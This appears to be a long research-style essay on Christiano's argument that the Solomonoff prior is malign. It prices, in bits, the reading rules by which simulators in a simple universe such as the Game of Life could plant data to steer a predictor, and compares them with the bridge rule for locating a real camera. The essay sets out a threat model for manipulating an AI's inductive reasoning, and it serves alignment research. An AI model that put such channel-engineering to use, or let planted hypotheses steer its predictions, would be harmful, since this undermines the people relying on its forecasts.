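When a universe starts from one pattern in an 8 by 8 box on an otherwise empty grid, the box is the only reference point for locating a cell. Picking out one of its 64 cells takes 6 bits, or almost none if the description of the pattern begins at that cell. Xu imagines living in the Game of Life and would choose to control the area around the original live cells, because a rule that samples one of those is shorter than a rule that samples some other cell.

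Other cells need coordinates. Picking one out of a square with a million cells on each side takes 40 bits, and every doubling of the side adds 2 bits. The number of bits needed depends on how arbitrary the cell's position is, not on its distance. The cell exactly $2^{1000}$ places to the right of the starting pattern has a short description, while nearly all the cells about as far away need a thousand bits or more.

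A random board has no lone pattern to measure from, but if it has edges, it also has corners and a centre, which take few bits to name. Specifying an arbitrary cell on a board with $2^{100{,}000}$ cells per side would take 200,000 bits, so the simulators would have to travel to a landmark. Nothing in Life moves faster than one cell per tick, so the journey could take around $2^{100{,}000}$ ticks, and the program must not start reading before they arrive.

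Decoding adds very little to the description length if a live cell means 1 and a dead cell means 0. Xu thinks copying a cell's value is simpler than reversing it, but the difference is at most about one bit.

Xu mentions more elaborate decodings, such as printing whether a particular pattern is present in a particular region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. Specifying an arbitrary 5 by 5 pattern would take 25 bits, plus the instructions for matching it. The odd-or-even rule doesn't need a specified location, but its output would be very hard to control, because the inhabitants would have to account for every live cell on the grid, including debris moving away from them.

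### Why the channel has to start late

If the program reads its cell from tick 0, it prints whatever the cell contains before anyone is alive. Those bits can match the camera's data only by luck. If they behave like coin flips, a thousand readings before the simulators take control would add a thousand bits to the description length of the simulator hypothesis.

One of the main objections in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique of Christiano's argument, is that most simple machines that produce intelligent life would start printing long before that life appears. To delay its output, a machine would need a cumbersome description of how to recognise that the right sort of inhabitants had evolved. In the discussion under the post, its author estimated the requirement that output has not yet begun at 18 bits, and guessed that an hour's thought would probably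 leave the estimate between 10 and 30. Eighteen bits corresponds to about one machine in 260,000. Christiano replied that he had in mind channels that start late, such as after a long delay or after a certain pattern has appeared.

Writing down an arbitrary start time T takes about $\log_2 T$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Our universe, for example, is about $8 \times 10^{60}$ Planck times old (the Planck time is the natural unit of time in fundamental physics), so specifying an arbitrary moment on that scale takes about 202 bits. This is more than Xu's estimate for the entire simulator hypothesis, which would seem to support a 2018 commenter's worry that the start time alone would take a huge number of bits.

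But the simulators can use any moment after they have taken control, including a round number such as a power of two. Every stretch of time that ends at least twice as late as it begins contains a power of two. A program can specify that power by its exponent, which reduces the length from $\log_2 T$ to roughly $\log_2 \log_2 T$ bits, plus an instruction to raise 2 to a power. For the age of our universe, the exponent takes about 8 bits, compared with 202 for the time itself. For a random board with $2^{100{,}000}$ cells per side, it takes 17 bits instead of 100,000.

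Xu's rule is even shorter because it uses one number, N, as both the delay and the interval. The program reads the cell at ticks 0, N, 2N and so on. If N is large enough for a civilisation to arise and take control before the second reading, only the first bit is left to chance, which adds one bit.

The drawback is that the simulators must keep control of the cell for a very long time. If the predictor has collected a megabyte of data, as Xu supposes, they must write 8 million bits, one every N ticks, which takes millions of times as long as they took to gain control. The prior doesn't penalise long running times, but their civilisation may not last that long. A rule with a separate, shorter interval needs a second number, which adds perhaps ten bits to its description and removes most of the wait.

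### Short names for enormous numbers

Xu proposes using whichever large number is easiest to specify, and mentions the busy beaver numbers. A busy beaver number is the largest number that a halting program of a given size can produce. No algorithm can compute these numbers from the size alone, so a reading rule that uses one has to contain the program that produces it, though that program can be very short.

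The best-documented examples come from the lambda calculus, a programming language made up only of functions, with no built-in numbers or arithmetic. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) presents a 49-bit program from a code golf challenge and proves that its result exceeds Graham's number, which is too large to write out even as a tower of powers that filled the observable universe. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but the proof is only about a page long.

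In the lambda calculus, a numeral applies a function a given number of times. The numeral 2 applies it twice and takes 16 bits. Each further unit adds 5 bits, so the numeral 64, written out in full, takes 326. Applying one numeral to another produces a power, so a row of four 2s, evaluated from the left, gives 4, then 16, then 65,536. A program can produce 65,536 in 34 bits by defining 2 once and using it four times. The 49-bit program produces a much larger number because it applies its own parts to themselves, so that the result of one round of repetition sets the number of repetitions in the next.

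BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the record output for each program length. These are some of the records that represent a number:

| Program length in bits | Number produced | Bits for an arbitrary number of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 35 | About 7.6 trillion | 43 |
| 36 | $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$ | 256 |
| 38 | $2^{65{,}536}$ | 65,536 |
| 39 | $3^{7.6\ \text{trillion}}$ | About 12 trillion |
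| 49 | More than Graham's number | Too many to write out |

A start time later than the present age of our universe, measured in Planck times, therefore takes at most 36 bits to specify in this language, and one late enough for the journey across the random board takes at most 39. These limits are firm, whereas most other numbers in this debate involve guesswork.

However, they hold only for the lambda calculus. According to Tromp, the smallest known Turing machine that exceeds Graham's number has 14 states and takes 168 bits to write down. The same records are also evidence against Xu's figure of 2 bytes. BusyBeaverWiki shows that no lambda calculus program of 20 bits or fewer has an output longer than itself, so a 16-bit reading rule in this language couldn't contain a large number. Xu's figure assumes a language with built-in arithmetic, such as the Linux calculator Tromp mentions, which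 accepts 9^9^9^99 as a complete 8-byte program. The reading rule can also reuse definitions from the rest of the program, such as a numeral 2 already defined in the code for the grid.

Despite the records, most large numbers have no short program. There are fewer than $2^{50}$ programs of 49 bits or less, so almost all the numbers below Graham's need far longer ones. This matters a great deal for a program that has to start reading at one exact tick, but hardly at all for simulators who can wait for a tick whose number has a short program.

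A proof about arithmetic gives us no reason to expect that anyone will be alive at the tick it specifies. A useful start time must fall after the simulators gain control of the cell and before they die out or lose it. In a universe that runs down, an extremely large number such as Graham's number would be far too late. A power of two with a modest exponent is a better choice, and it is probably also shorter to write in a language with arithmetic. If the rule uses a landmark to specify the place and direct copying for the decoding, it might take between 15 and 30 bits in all, so Xu's figure of 16 is optimistic but not unreasonable.

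### Waiting for a signal

The commenter who worried in 2018 about the start time also suggested a way to avoid specifying one. The program checks a particular cell until a certain short sequence of values appears there, then starts to print. If natural processes are unlikely to produce the sequence, the simulators can think for as long as they want and then start the output by producing it.

A trigger also means the simulators don't have to guess the start time. If the start time were fixed, they would have to put the first bit of the camera's data into the cell at exactly that tick. With a trigger, they have to guess the sequence instead, but they can send it whenever they are ready.

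An arbitrary trigger of n bits takes n bits to write down, plus the instructions for comparing it with what the cell shows. It must also be long enough not to occur by chance. Suppose that the cell behaves like a fair coin until the simulators take over. A given sequence of n values then turns up about once in $2^n$ readings, so the expected number of accidents in T readings is about

$$T \cdot 2^{-n}$$

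To keep this below one in a thousand, n has to be about $\log_2 T + 10$. For $8 \times 10^{60}$ readings, n is about 212 bits, slightly more than an arbitrary start time would take. So if the cell is random, an arbitrary trigger saves no bits.

Life is much less random than that. Most starting patterns settle down, as Gardner reported, and a cell in settled debris keeps one value or repeats a short cycle. An irregular sequence of 20 or 30 values might never appear there unless somebody produced it. That is only a guess, since nobody seems to have estimated how often a given sequence would appear in a universe active enough to produce intelligence.

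A trigger can also be long and still have a short description, just as a start time can. Coin flips would produce the first thousand binary digits of the square root of 2 with probability $2^{-1000}$, but a program far shorter than a thousand bits can compute them. A thousand 1s in a row has an even shorter description, but it would be a poor trigger in Life, because a cell in a stable figure can stay alive indefinitely. Christiano's condition in the discussion with his critic is that the start sequence should be simple and should never have appeared in history, and it is difficult to satisfy both parts at once.

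The program could search the whole grid for the trigger instead of specifying a location. But then a chance match anywhere starts the output, and with V cells to search, n has to grow by $\log_2 V$, the number of bits needed to name an arbitrary cell. Christiano accepts that the simulators have a similar disadvantage. They live later than the person with the camera, in a larger world where more is going on, so a rule that looks for some interesting structure has more candidates to choose from. He thinks this effect is tiny compared with the simulators' advantages.

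### Channels out of reach

Most of our universe is so far away that nothing humanity does can affect it. Xu objects that if most of the simple ways to sample a universe are likewise beyond its inhabitants' reach, whatever they can control will have very little weight. A channel can be out of reach because of its position, or because it has been printing since tick 0.

Position matters less in the Game of Life than in our universe. Life's grid doesn't expand, so simulators there can eventually reach a distant cell if debris doesn't block the way. In an expanding universe, some places stay out of reach for ever, so the simulators would have to use the shortest rule that samples a place they can reach. If they can reach one in a thousand of the places with short descriptions, this restriction adds about 10 bits. The objection would be fatal only if they could reach none of those places.

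Xu credits Christiano with the reply that the objection applies to every hypothesis that predicts well. The camera didn't exist when our universe began, so the intended hypothesis needs a start time too. Simple sampling rules predict the camera's data badly in both universes, and the simulators' rule only has to be simple compared with its rivals. Another participant in the 2018 discussion went further, arguing that any method of finding the camera's start time would work equally well in the simulators' universe.

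Both programs need an entry for the start time, but the two entries need not be equal, so they may not cancel. Counting ticks works in both universes, but a rule that waits for a particular kind of sensor to appear doesn't help anyone in Life. The difference probably favours the simulators, because they can begin at a moment with a short name, while the camera starts at a moment its owner chose without considering program length. The simulators may need to start much later than the camera, which counts against them, but with names as short as those in the table, even an enormous delay adds few bits.

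The reply from symmetry is therefore weaker than Xu's second reply, that a program which starts at some large number isn't much longer than one which starts at 0. The second reply doesn't depend on the camera. It needs only a universe where the simulators are still in control when the moment comes.

### One reading per tick

An interval of one tick has the shortest description, since it requires no number. Xu considers the objection that this would be too fast for the simulators, who might well be able to reproduce our world inside the Game of Life but not to compute a new bit of camera data every tick.

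He replies that they can do the computation first, store the result and broadcast it later. Then it doesn't matter how slowly they think, but the transmitter may still be too slow. To write an arbitrary message at one bit per tick, a machine must put the cell and its eight neighbours into a suitable state at every tick, even though the bit it has just written affects all those neighbours. Xu concedes that such a machine may be impossible, and that in our universe the speed of light may rule out full control of some channels. The simulators would then use the simplest channel they can control.

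An arbitrary reading interval of up to a thousand ticks adds 10 bits, and a power of two in that range adds about 3, plus the instruction. If a transmitter needs a million ticks per bit, an arbitrary interval of that size adds 20 bits and a power of two adds about 5. Physical limits on speed therefore lengthen the reading rule only slightly, unless the simulators can't control a slower channel either. This reply doesn't depend on a comparison with the camera. Such a comparison would probably help the simulators further, because the intended hypothesis also needs an interval, which has to fit the rate at which the hardware happens to store its data.

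### Pointers to very late times

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes an obstacle that Wyeth credits to Abram Demski. Evolution in Adversaria probably has to happen fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be too complicated. Wyeth adds that the simple ways around this seem open to his objection to hard-coded intelligence, since a rule such as "start when intelligent life appears" has to define intelligence.

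His point is convincing for rules that detect intelligence, but a start time such as $2^{256}$ contains no information about minds. The intended hypothesis can include the same number for the same number of bits and gain nothing, because the camera isn't running at that moment. A trigger falls in between. A fixed string of 30 bits doesn't define intelligence, but a general test for "something that nature would never produce" comes close to doing so, and might help to find artefacts in our universe too.

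Demski's objection has more force in the set-up that Wyeth and Dai discuss, where the program points at one of the many simulations of our world that Adversaria is running. A simulation could start at any time and place in a vast, crowded universe, so the time and place may each need a long description. In Christiano's version, the simulators copy the results of their simulation to a place and time that a short rule would read. The program never has to locate the simulation itself, so it doesn't matter when or where it ran. The simulators still have to work out which short rule to write for, even though they can never see what the program prints.

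## Pricing nature's reading rule: finding one camera in our physics

In Christiano's example, the person puts the camera wherever it is useful, without considering which locations a short program would read. The camera stores its data in whatever format its makers found practical. The bridge rule has to describe both the location and the format.

### Why the right physics is not enough

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses an absurd example to show how little a description of the universe may predict by itself. The binary numbers written one after another, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, form an endless string. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including a full record of our universe and all the footage that any camera will ever take. But predicting anything with it requires knowing where in the string to look,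 and specifying the position takes about as many bits as the record itself, or about a million bits for a million-bit recording.

Hutter's remedy is to include the address in the length of the theory. A complete theory, in his sense, consists of a program q that generates a universe and a program s that extracts one observer's data from it. He uses a video camera as the observer, fixed on Earth or mounted on a robot, so s has to contain the camera's location, orientation and powers of perception. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest

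$$\mathrm{Length}(q)+\mathrm{Length}(s)$$

He calls the second part observer localisation. In the intended hypothesis, q is the laws and the starting state, and s is the bridge rule. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adopts the same principle of minimising the combined length of q and s rather than the length of the physics alone.

The two lengths can trade off. Hutter considers the astronomical tables available in 1600. A model with the Earth at the centre gives the planets' positions in the sky more or less directly. A model with the Sun at the centre needs an extra calculation in s to convert its positions into what an astronomer on Earth would see. If both were perfectly accurate, the Sun-centred model would be better only if its laws were shorter by more than the length of that conversion.

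### An address by coordinates

The most direct bridge rule states a position and a time. Picking out one of N possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the length depends on how finely the rule divides the universe. The observable universe has a radius r of about $4.4 \times 10^{26}$ metres, and its volume in cubic metres is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{80}$$

The universe's age is about 14 billion years, or $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds. For the finest division of space and time, we can use the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres, and the Planck time.

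| What the coordinates pick out | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A cubic metre | $3.6 \times 10^{80}$ | 268 |
| A second | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 59 |
| A cube one Planck length across | $8.5 \times 10^{184}$ | 614 |
| One Planck time | $8 \times 10^{60}$ | 202 |

An address that picks out a cubic metre and a second takes 327 bits, and one at the Planck scale takes about 816. A cubic metre is too coarse, since it would hold the whole camera and other things too, and the Planck scale is far finer than any part of a camera. A cube one millimetre across is about the right size for a wire and takes 30 bits more than a cubic metre. A microsecond takes 20 bits more than a second, so the full address takes 377 bits.

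These coordinates work only for an instant. The Earth moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the cosmic background radiation, so a fixed cubic metre would contain the camera for around three microseconds. A straight path at constant speed would work for longer, but within about ten seconds the Earth's rotation would carry a camera near the equator a metre off that path. The rule must either describe a curved path or specify a particular lump of matter to follow.

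The observable universe is by definition the part we can see, so it is centred on us, and a program can't count from its centre unless it already specifies where we are. The program generates the whole universe, which may be larger. Hutter mentions that in inflation models it is vastly larger than the visible part. A radius ten times as long adds 10 bits to the address, and a universe with $10^{100}$ times the volume adds 332.

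Quantum physics can raise the figure further. A program that computes every branch, meaning every way the random events could have turned out, must also specify our branch. That takes one bit for each even-odds event that affects whether the camera exists or what it records. If the program draws the outcomes at random instead, the same bits are counted as noise. Hutter says this randomness adds huge constants to otherwise elegant theories. Much of this added length should cancel, as the camera's own noise does. Events that only change the camera's location shouldn't be counted twice, since other coordinates of the same length would find it there.

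A program can always use coordinates to locate the camera. For a universe of a given size, the coordinate figure is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest address, apart from the instructions for using the coordinates and following the camera.

### An address by description

Hutter's address refers to things in the universe's history, as Dai's pointer can. He sorts the stars by date of creation and gives the Sun's place in the list. He estimates that very roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so the index takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes another 33.

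The total is 111 bits, about a third of the 327 bits needed to give coordinates for a cubic metre and a second. Hutter remarks that coordinates would take more bits, but "still only very few". They are few for his purpose of comparing theories that differ enormously in what they predict. Here, the choice between the simulators and the camera can depend on a few dozen bits, so a difference of 216 bits matters a great deal.

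They are also few compared with Hutter's guess for the laws themselves, which are counted separately from the bridge rule. He thinks a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. If so, our laws would be much longer than any bridge rule considered here, and simulators with laws as short as Life's would have a large advantage before counting the bits needed to find a camera. Hutter calls these numbers a quick rule-of-thumb guess.

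His 111 bits cover only the index numbers. To sort the stars, the program also needs a definition of a star in terms of fields and particles. The definition can be crude, because it doesn't have to match the astronomers' definition. The program might list every region above a certain density in order of appearance. If the list contains a thousand false entries for every real star, the index grows by only 10 bits, and a better definition may take more bits than that.

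In general, a definition of D bits that cuts the list from $N_1$ entries to $N_2$ shortens the address only if

$$D < \log_2(N_1/N_2)$$

Suppose that one star in a billion has inhabitants who build cameras. A definition that picks out those stars saves 30 bits, so it is worth including only if it is shorter than 30 bits. Even a perfect definition that picked out only the Sun would save no more than 75 bits. So intelligence helps to pick out our planet, as Wyeth argues, only if the universe's physics already makes intelligence extremely short to describe.

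The program can also mix the two methods. Once it has found the Earth, it can use coordinates that turn with the planet, so it no longer has to specify a path through space for a stationary camera. Specifying a square metre of the Earth's surface takes 49 bits, a height within a one-kilometre range takes 10, and a second in the Earth's history takes 57. Refining these to a millimetre and a microsecond takes another 50, as before. With the 78 bits for the star and the planet, the address comes to 244 bits, compared with 377 for coordinates alone. This method requires definitions of a star and a planet, but not of a camera.

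A rule such as "the first device such that..." could be much shorter still, because "first" needs no index. But in a universe with many civilisations, the first camera almost certainly isn't ours, so we need an index to pick ours out. If one star in a billion has camera builders and each such civilisation makes a hundred billion sensors, there are $3 \times 10^{24}$ sensors, and the index takes 82 bits. That is 162 bits fewer than the mixed address takes, and the rule doesn't have to define a star or a planet. It also doesn't have to specify a start time, since it can begin when the device does.

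What is left is to define a sensor in physical terms. "Something whose internal state depends on the light falling on it" is short but includes eyes, leaves and sunburnt skin. Limiting it to things that also keep an orderly record would take more bits, and nobody seems to have written such a definition down. (A rule might instead look for a sensor whose data matter to somebody's decisions, which is a different kind of search.)

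The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined using the universal prior to reason about who and where one is, doubts that anyone can guess which address is shortest. He imagines ten identical people in ten rooms numbered with the first ten primes. Their hats get larger from right to left, and every second hat has a singing pigeon on it. A reading rule could pick out a person by number, hat, pigeon or something nobody would think of, and these rules favour different people. Carlsmith complains that enthusiasts tend to settle on a rule that comes easily to mind, such as sampling a point in space and time, without showing that it is the shortest.

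His complaint is fair if we treat the figures above as estimates. They still hold as upper bounds, though, because a shorter rule that nobody has thought of can only lower the total.

He also asks why he isn't a quark. A rule that reads off a quark's state needs only terms that physics already contains, whereas a rule that reads off a person's observations needs the concept of an observer, which seems to take a long description. If shorter rules have more weight, he would have expected to be something more like a quark. For a camera, the footage rules out the quark rules, since they print the wrong bits. But his point about concepts still applies, because every word in "the first device such that..." has to be translated into the language of particles, and the English sentence is a poor guide to the length of the translation.

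He also suspects that the shortest program may not divide neatly into a world and a rule for reading it. The rule might, for instance, reuse the code for the laws as a set of coordinates. This is a smaller problem here because K(B | P, I) already allows for such reuse.

### From magnetised metal to bits

Finding the right piece of hardware doesn't yet yield any data. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that our physics is the Game of Life and the camera's data are on a hard drive. The drive is moving quickly through the grid, and the bits are stored as the magnetisation of pieces of it. Each bit is a pattern spread over many cells, so no single cell is alive when the bit is 1 and dead when it is 0. The pattern means something only because of how engineers designed the drive.

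A simple output instruction for such a machine might print a 0 whenever the program updates a cell with three live neighbours. Christiano argues that reading a drive would require a great many more instructions, but he doesn't count them. At one point he supposes that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of all possible output rules read one particular camera, which would mean the bridge rule takes 1,000 bits to specify, but he says he chose the number arbitrarily.

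In our physics, a rule for reading one patch of the drive would have to select a property such as the spin of electrons, average it over the patch, compare the result with a direction fixed to the drive, and print the sign. It would then have to find the next patch. Drives arrange their patches in circular tracks, often scatter a file over separate blocks, and add error-correcting bits. Undoing all this could easily take more code than reading one patch.

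*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, is about consciousness, but its argument also depends on the length of the bridge rule. It divides a model of the world into the physics, a bridge that turns the state of a region into observations, and a pointer to one region. (The bridge rule counted here includes both the bridge and the pointer.) The post argues that a bridge that refers to computations is longer than one that refers directly to a physical quantity, because it has to contain every layer of interpretation. In a computer, for example, these layers run from electrical components through logic gates, machine code and programming languages to applications.

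The post's writer isn't fully persuaded, and has a strong intuition that there is a simple theory of when a physical object carries out a given computation. Such a theory might cover all the layers at once, and a bridge rule could use it to decode our camera. But no agreed theory exists, and the writer concedes that a simple definition might be uncomputable, in which case no program could use it.

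Suppose that at some point the data travel along a wire one bit at a time, with a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A bridge rule can avoid most of the layers by reading the data there, and it then needs only the electrical quantity, a threshold and a sampling interval. To stay within half a bit of the signal over 8 million bits, the rule must give the interval to one part in 16 million, which takes 24 bits. The camera's own clock also has to be that steady. If it runs off by one part in a million, the rule is half a bit out after 500,000 bits. Resetting the timing whenever the voltage changes would solve the problem, but it would add a few instructions. Many real connections are less convenient because they recode the data or send several bits side by side.

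Christiano also mentions a program that tries short extraction methods one after another until it finds one with a certain property. This program contains a test instead of a decoder. "Each frame resembles the one before" might be a short test for video, but footage from every other camera would pass it, and so would many slow natural processes. The program would still need an index to specify which passing method to use.

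### Between 150 and 1,000 bits

The length of a definition or a decoder depends on how many operations it uses and how many the language offers. Selecting one of 32 operations takes 5 bits, and selecting one of a thousand takes 10. The short total below assumes 14 operations at 5 bits each for defining and decoding, and the long one assumes 75 operations at 10 bits each.

| Part of the bridge rule | Short | Long |
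|---|---|---|
| Index numbers and coordinates | 82 | 244 |
| Definitions of the things the address refers to | 40 | 300 |
| Decoding | 30 | 450 |
| Total | 152 | 994 |

Only the first row rests on arithmetic, and its numbers of stars, civilisations and sensors are rough. The other two rows are guesses about programs that nobody has written. They account for 680 of the 842 bits between the two totals, so a better estimate would require someone to write the definition of a sensor and the decoder in the terms of a physical theory, and more precise astronomy would hardly help.

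The short total is harder to defend. The 71-byte (568-bit) GolfScript program computes only a single step of Life, whereas 14 operations would have to define a sensor and decode its output in a far more complicated physics. They might be enough if the code for the laws already contained most of the necessary terms, and a language unusually well suited to our physics would also help. No general method can prove that a program is the shortest, so a rule shorter than 150 bits may still exist.

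The long total isn't a firm limit either, because it assumes that the universe contains about as many stars as the part we can see. If the laws and starting state produce a universe $10^{100}$ times larger, with stars throughout, the index grows by 332 bits in both columns, unless our region has a distinguishing feature that is short to describe.

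## Why a channel built to be read can cost less, and whether its builders can find it

If the bridge rule takes at least 150 bits and the simulators' reading rule takes no more than 30, the simulator hypothesis is at least 120 bits shorter on this entry alone. It isn't obvious why the simulators' rule should be shorter, since both rules pick one stream of bits out of a whole universe. A commenter told Christiano that an awkward channel looks like just as much of a problem for the simulators as for the intended hypothesis, so the argument needs some asymmetry between them. Christiano replied that the simulators can use whichever channel is least awkward.

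### Choosing the channel before writing the message

People who install a camera don't consider how a program would read it, so the bridge rule has to describe whatever they happened to build. The simulators first study the reading rules, then write their message in a location that a short rule specifies.

Christiano describes how the builders might find such a channel. They simulate other civilisations to learn which machines people elsewhere use to define a universal prior. In his story, something equivalent to a Turing machine turns up in perhaps one civilisation in a million. For each likely machine on which their own physics has a short description, they work out the simplest ways to extract bits from their universe. They set aside the channels they can't control and write to as many of the rest as their resources allow.

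Patient simulators could do much of this by brute force. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits, and the simulators could try each one as a reading rule on a record of their own history. Some rules would run forever without printing anything, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The simulators would therefore have to give up on any rule that had printed nothing after some length of time, and they might miss one that starts printing extremely late.

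The simulators don't have to discover which rule is true, because the prior contains a separate program for each rule, and each program contains them. If a program's rule reads something the simulators don't control, its output doesn't match what any camera would record, and the first observations eliminate it. The remaining programs have rules that read the message.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example in which we control the channel. One program in the prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone able to move iron on and off the Moon could send any message through this program. But the program has to describe the Moon, iron and a date, so it has very little weight. The simulators want a channel that is just as easy to control but takes far fewer bits to describe.

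### Adding the weights of several channels

Let C be the set of reading rules for which the simulators write their message. The two weights to compare are

$$W_{sim}=\sum_{r\in C}c_r\,2^{-K(r\mid P',I')}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{cam}=2^{-K(B\mid P,I)}$$

K(r | P′, I′) is the length of rule r, given the laws and starting state of the simulators' universe, and K(B | P, I) is the length of the bridge rule. The factor $c_r$ is the fraction of participating civilisations that write the message where r reads it. The simulators' saving on the reading rule, in bits, is

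$$\log_2\frac{W_{sim}}{W_{cam}}$$

The camera's weight can also be a sum over the wire, the memory chip and the disk, but nobody chose those places to make their rules short or numerous.

In this invented example, a simple universe starts from one marked cell and has something like energy. Seven short rules read it, and the bridge rule for a camera in our universe takes 50 bits. The last column gives the weight that each rule adds to $W_{sim}$, in units of $2^{-33}$.

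| Invented reading rule | Bits | Do the simulators use it? | Weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked cell, every tick from tick 0 | 20 | No, it prints before they exist | 0 |
| Marked cell, at interval N after a long delay | 30 | Yes | 8 |
| Marked cell, at interval 2N after the same delay | 31 | No, it conflicts with the 30-bit rule | 0 |
| Most energetic events, in order of time | 31 | Yes | 4 |
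| Commonest long pattern in the universe | 32 | Yes | 2 |
| Largest clumps of matter, in order of size | 33 | Yes | 1 |
| Last cell to change before all activity stops | 33 | Yes | 1 |

The total is 16 units, or $2^{-29}$. The five channels together weigh as much as one 29-bit rule, which is 21 bits shorter than the bridge rule, so this entry favours the simulators by about 2 million to 1. The 20-bit rule weighs a thousand times as much as any rule the simulators use, but it doesn't count against them because it prints the wrong data, as do the short rules in our universe.

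The 31-bit rule for the marked cell conflicts with the 30-bit rule because it reads only every second bit of what the simulators write for the 30-bit rule. In 2016 Christiano suggested choosing between conflicting channels at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the example, this would give the simulators an average weight of 6.7 units instead of the 8 they get by always choosing the heavier rule, a loss of about a quarter of a bit. He later agreed that a civilisation that understood the situation well would do better to concentrate on the best set of channels.

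Using five channels instead of the best one gains only one bit here, so most of the saving comes from the shortest rule the simulators can control. Xu suggests that simulators might need only very small regions of space to get most of the influence available to them, because a channel's weight falls exponentially with its complexity. But each extra bit also doubles the number of possible rules while halving the weight of each, so long rules can still matter if there are enough of them. Small regions are enough only if comparatively few of the longer rules read something the simulators can control.

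### Ways to make a channel cheap

Location is the easiest thing to exploit. The weights of all the rules that read places in a universe can't add up to more than one, so if a universe has infinitely many places, the total weight of the rules that read a given place must shrink towards zero as we go through them. Christiano expects cells in the small region where the universe started to get more weight than distant ones. His first example was an automaton that begins with a single non-zero cell.

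Copies help with rules that would otherwise need an index. Suppose a rule lists every structure of some kind in the simulators' universe and picks one by an arbitrary number. With N structures on the list, a particular one takes $\log_2 N$ bits. But if the simulators put the same message in a fraction f of them, then fN different index numbers all work, and the combined cost is

$$\log_2 N-\log_2(fN)=\log_2(1/f)$$

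The length of the index doesn't depend on the size of the list. If the simulators build one in every thousand structures of that kind, the index takes about 10 bits, however large their universe is. Picking out a single camera needs the full $\log_2 N$ bits, which came to 82 for a list of all the sensors in the observable universe. Christiano makes the same comparison without numbers. He thinks the message already beats the camera's data under this kind of rule if it takes up a larger fraction of the interesting structures in the simulators' universe than the camera's data does in ours.

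This works only if all the copies carry the same data. If the simulators divide the copies among a million data streams, each stream gets a millionth of them, which adds 20 bits to the target entry.

A rule can also specify extreme events without an index. A civilisation could run physics experiments more violent than anything in nature and encode a bit in some property of each collision. A rule that reads the most energetic events in history would then find the message. Christiano supposes that a fraction $2^{-600}$ of all output rules read such events, compared with $2^{-1000}$ for a particular camera. This would give the simulators an advantage of 400 bits, but both numbers are only illustrations.

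His other suggestions use other extremes. The simulators could arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern, send the data outwards at unprecedented energies, or shape the distribution of matter when the universe breaks apart. They could also make their message the most frequent result of some recording procedure. A camera on Earth isn't the largest, latest, most common or most energetic thing of any simply defined kind, so a program has no equally short way to refer to it.

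A rule that relies on superlatives would read the wrong thing, however, if a natural event or another civilisation exceeded whatever the simulators build. The simulators can study nature and so leave some safety margin over natural events, but rivals are harder to rule out. Christiano thinks that civilisations with the same plan would probably bargain early and avoid a wasteful contest.

The form of the data matters as well as its location. In the Game of Life, the simulators could use a large machine to force one cell through the right sequence of values on consecutive ticks. A rule for reading one cell is shorter than a rule for reading an assortment of cells, which is shorter than a rule for reading a hard drive. The complicated part is then the machinery around the cell, which the program doesn't describe.

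These methods are compatible, and Christiano's simulators use many at once because most take them very little effort and because different reading rules will find different encodings. The work may be immense by our standards (he mentions a billion billion years of effort) and still take only a tiny fraction of such a civilisation's resources. If it is too much for most such civilisations, the participation entry becomes larger, but the reading rule stays as short as before.

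### Kosoy's diagnosis

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, traces the simulators' advantage to the bridge rule. In her story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wants a theory of its own observations, so the theory has to explain why the being is itself and not one of the wizards or a village milkmaid. The idea of a simulation does little to explain the world's simple laws, but it would explain the being's viewpoint very well, because simulators would take an interest in whoever makes the important decisions. They would encode that viewpoint in the "simplest microscopic degrees of freedom" they can control. A degree of freedom is a quantity that can vary independently of others, such as the value of one cell.

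Kosoy calls an agent "cartesian" if its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. Such hypotheses need bridge rules, and in her view the malign ones have an advantage because their bridge rules have shorter descriptions. She concludes that the problem would affect any cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and can reason well enough about which civilisations simple universes tend to produce, not just one that uses the universal prior. Adding a preference for fast programs wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. She thinks a robust defence probably requires an agent that isn't cartesian.

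Her diagnosis fits the arithmetic, since the laws and starting states may favour either side modestly, whereas the bridge rule could be hundreds of bits longer than the simulators' rule. She also calls the malign hypotheses astronomically more likely from a cartesian agent's point of view, but the review gives no bit count, and the bits for participation and target must be subtracted from what the shorter rule saves.

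The summoned being also differs from the universal prior in that it works out what simulators would want and where they would probably put their message, so the two sides can coordinate on a location. The prior gives each reading rule a weight fixed by its length, regardless of anyone's motives, and the simulators have to find the heavily weighted rules without help.

### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen argued in 2021 that the simulators can't find these channels. He describes the universal prior as a mixture of Turing machines, each given coin flips as input. Each machine has a table of instructions that specifies, for every situation, what it writes on its work tapes, how the tape heads move, which state comes next, and what, if anything, it writes on the output tape. Among machines with the same number of states, every table is equally likely.

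The inhabitants can discover the instructions for the work tapes by experiment, because those instructions are their laws of physics. The output instructions are a separate part of the table, and every way of filling them in is equally likely whatever the physics. The inhabitants also can't observe the output, so they have no evidence about which instructions produce it.

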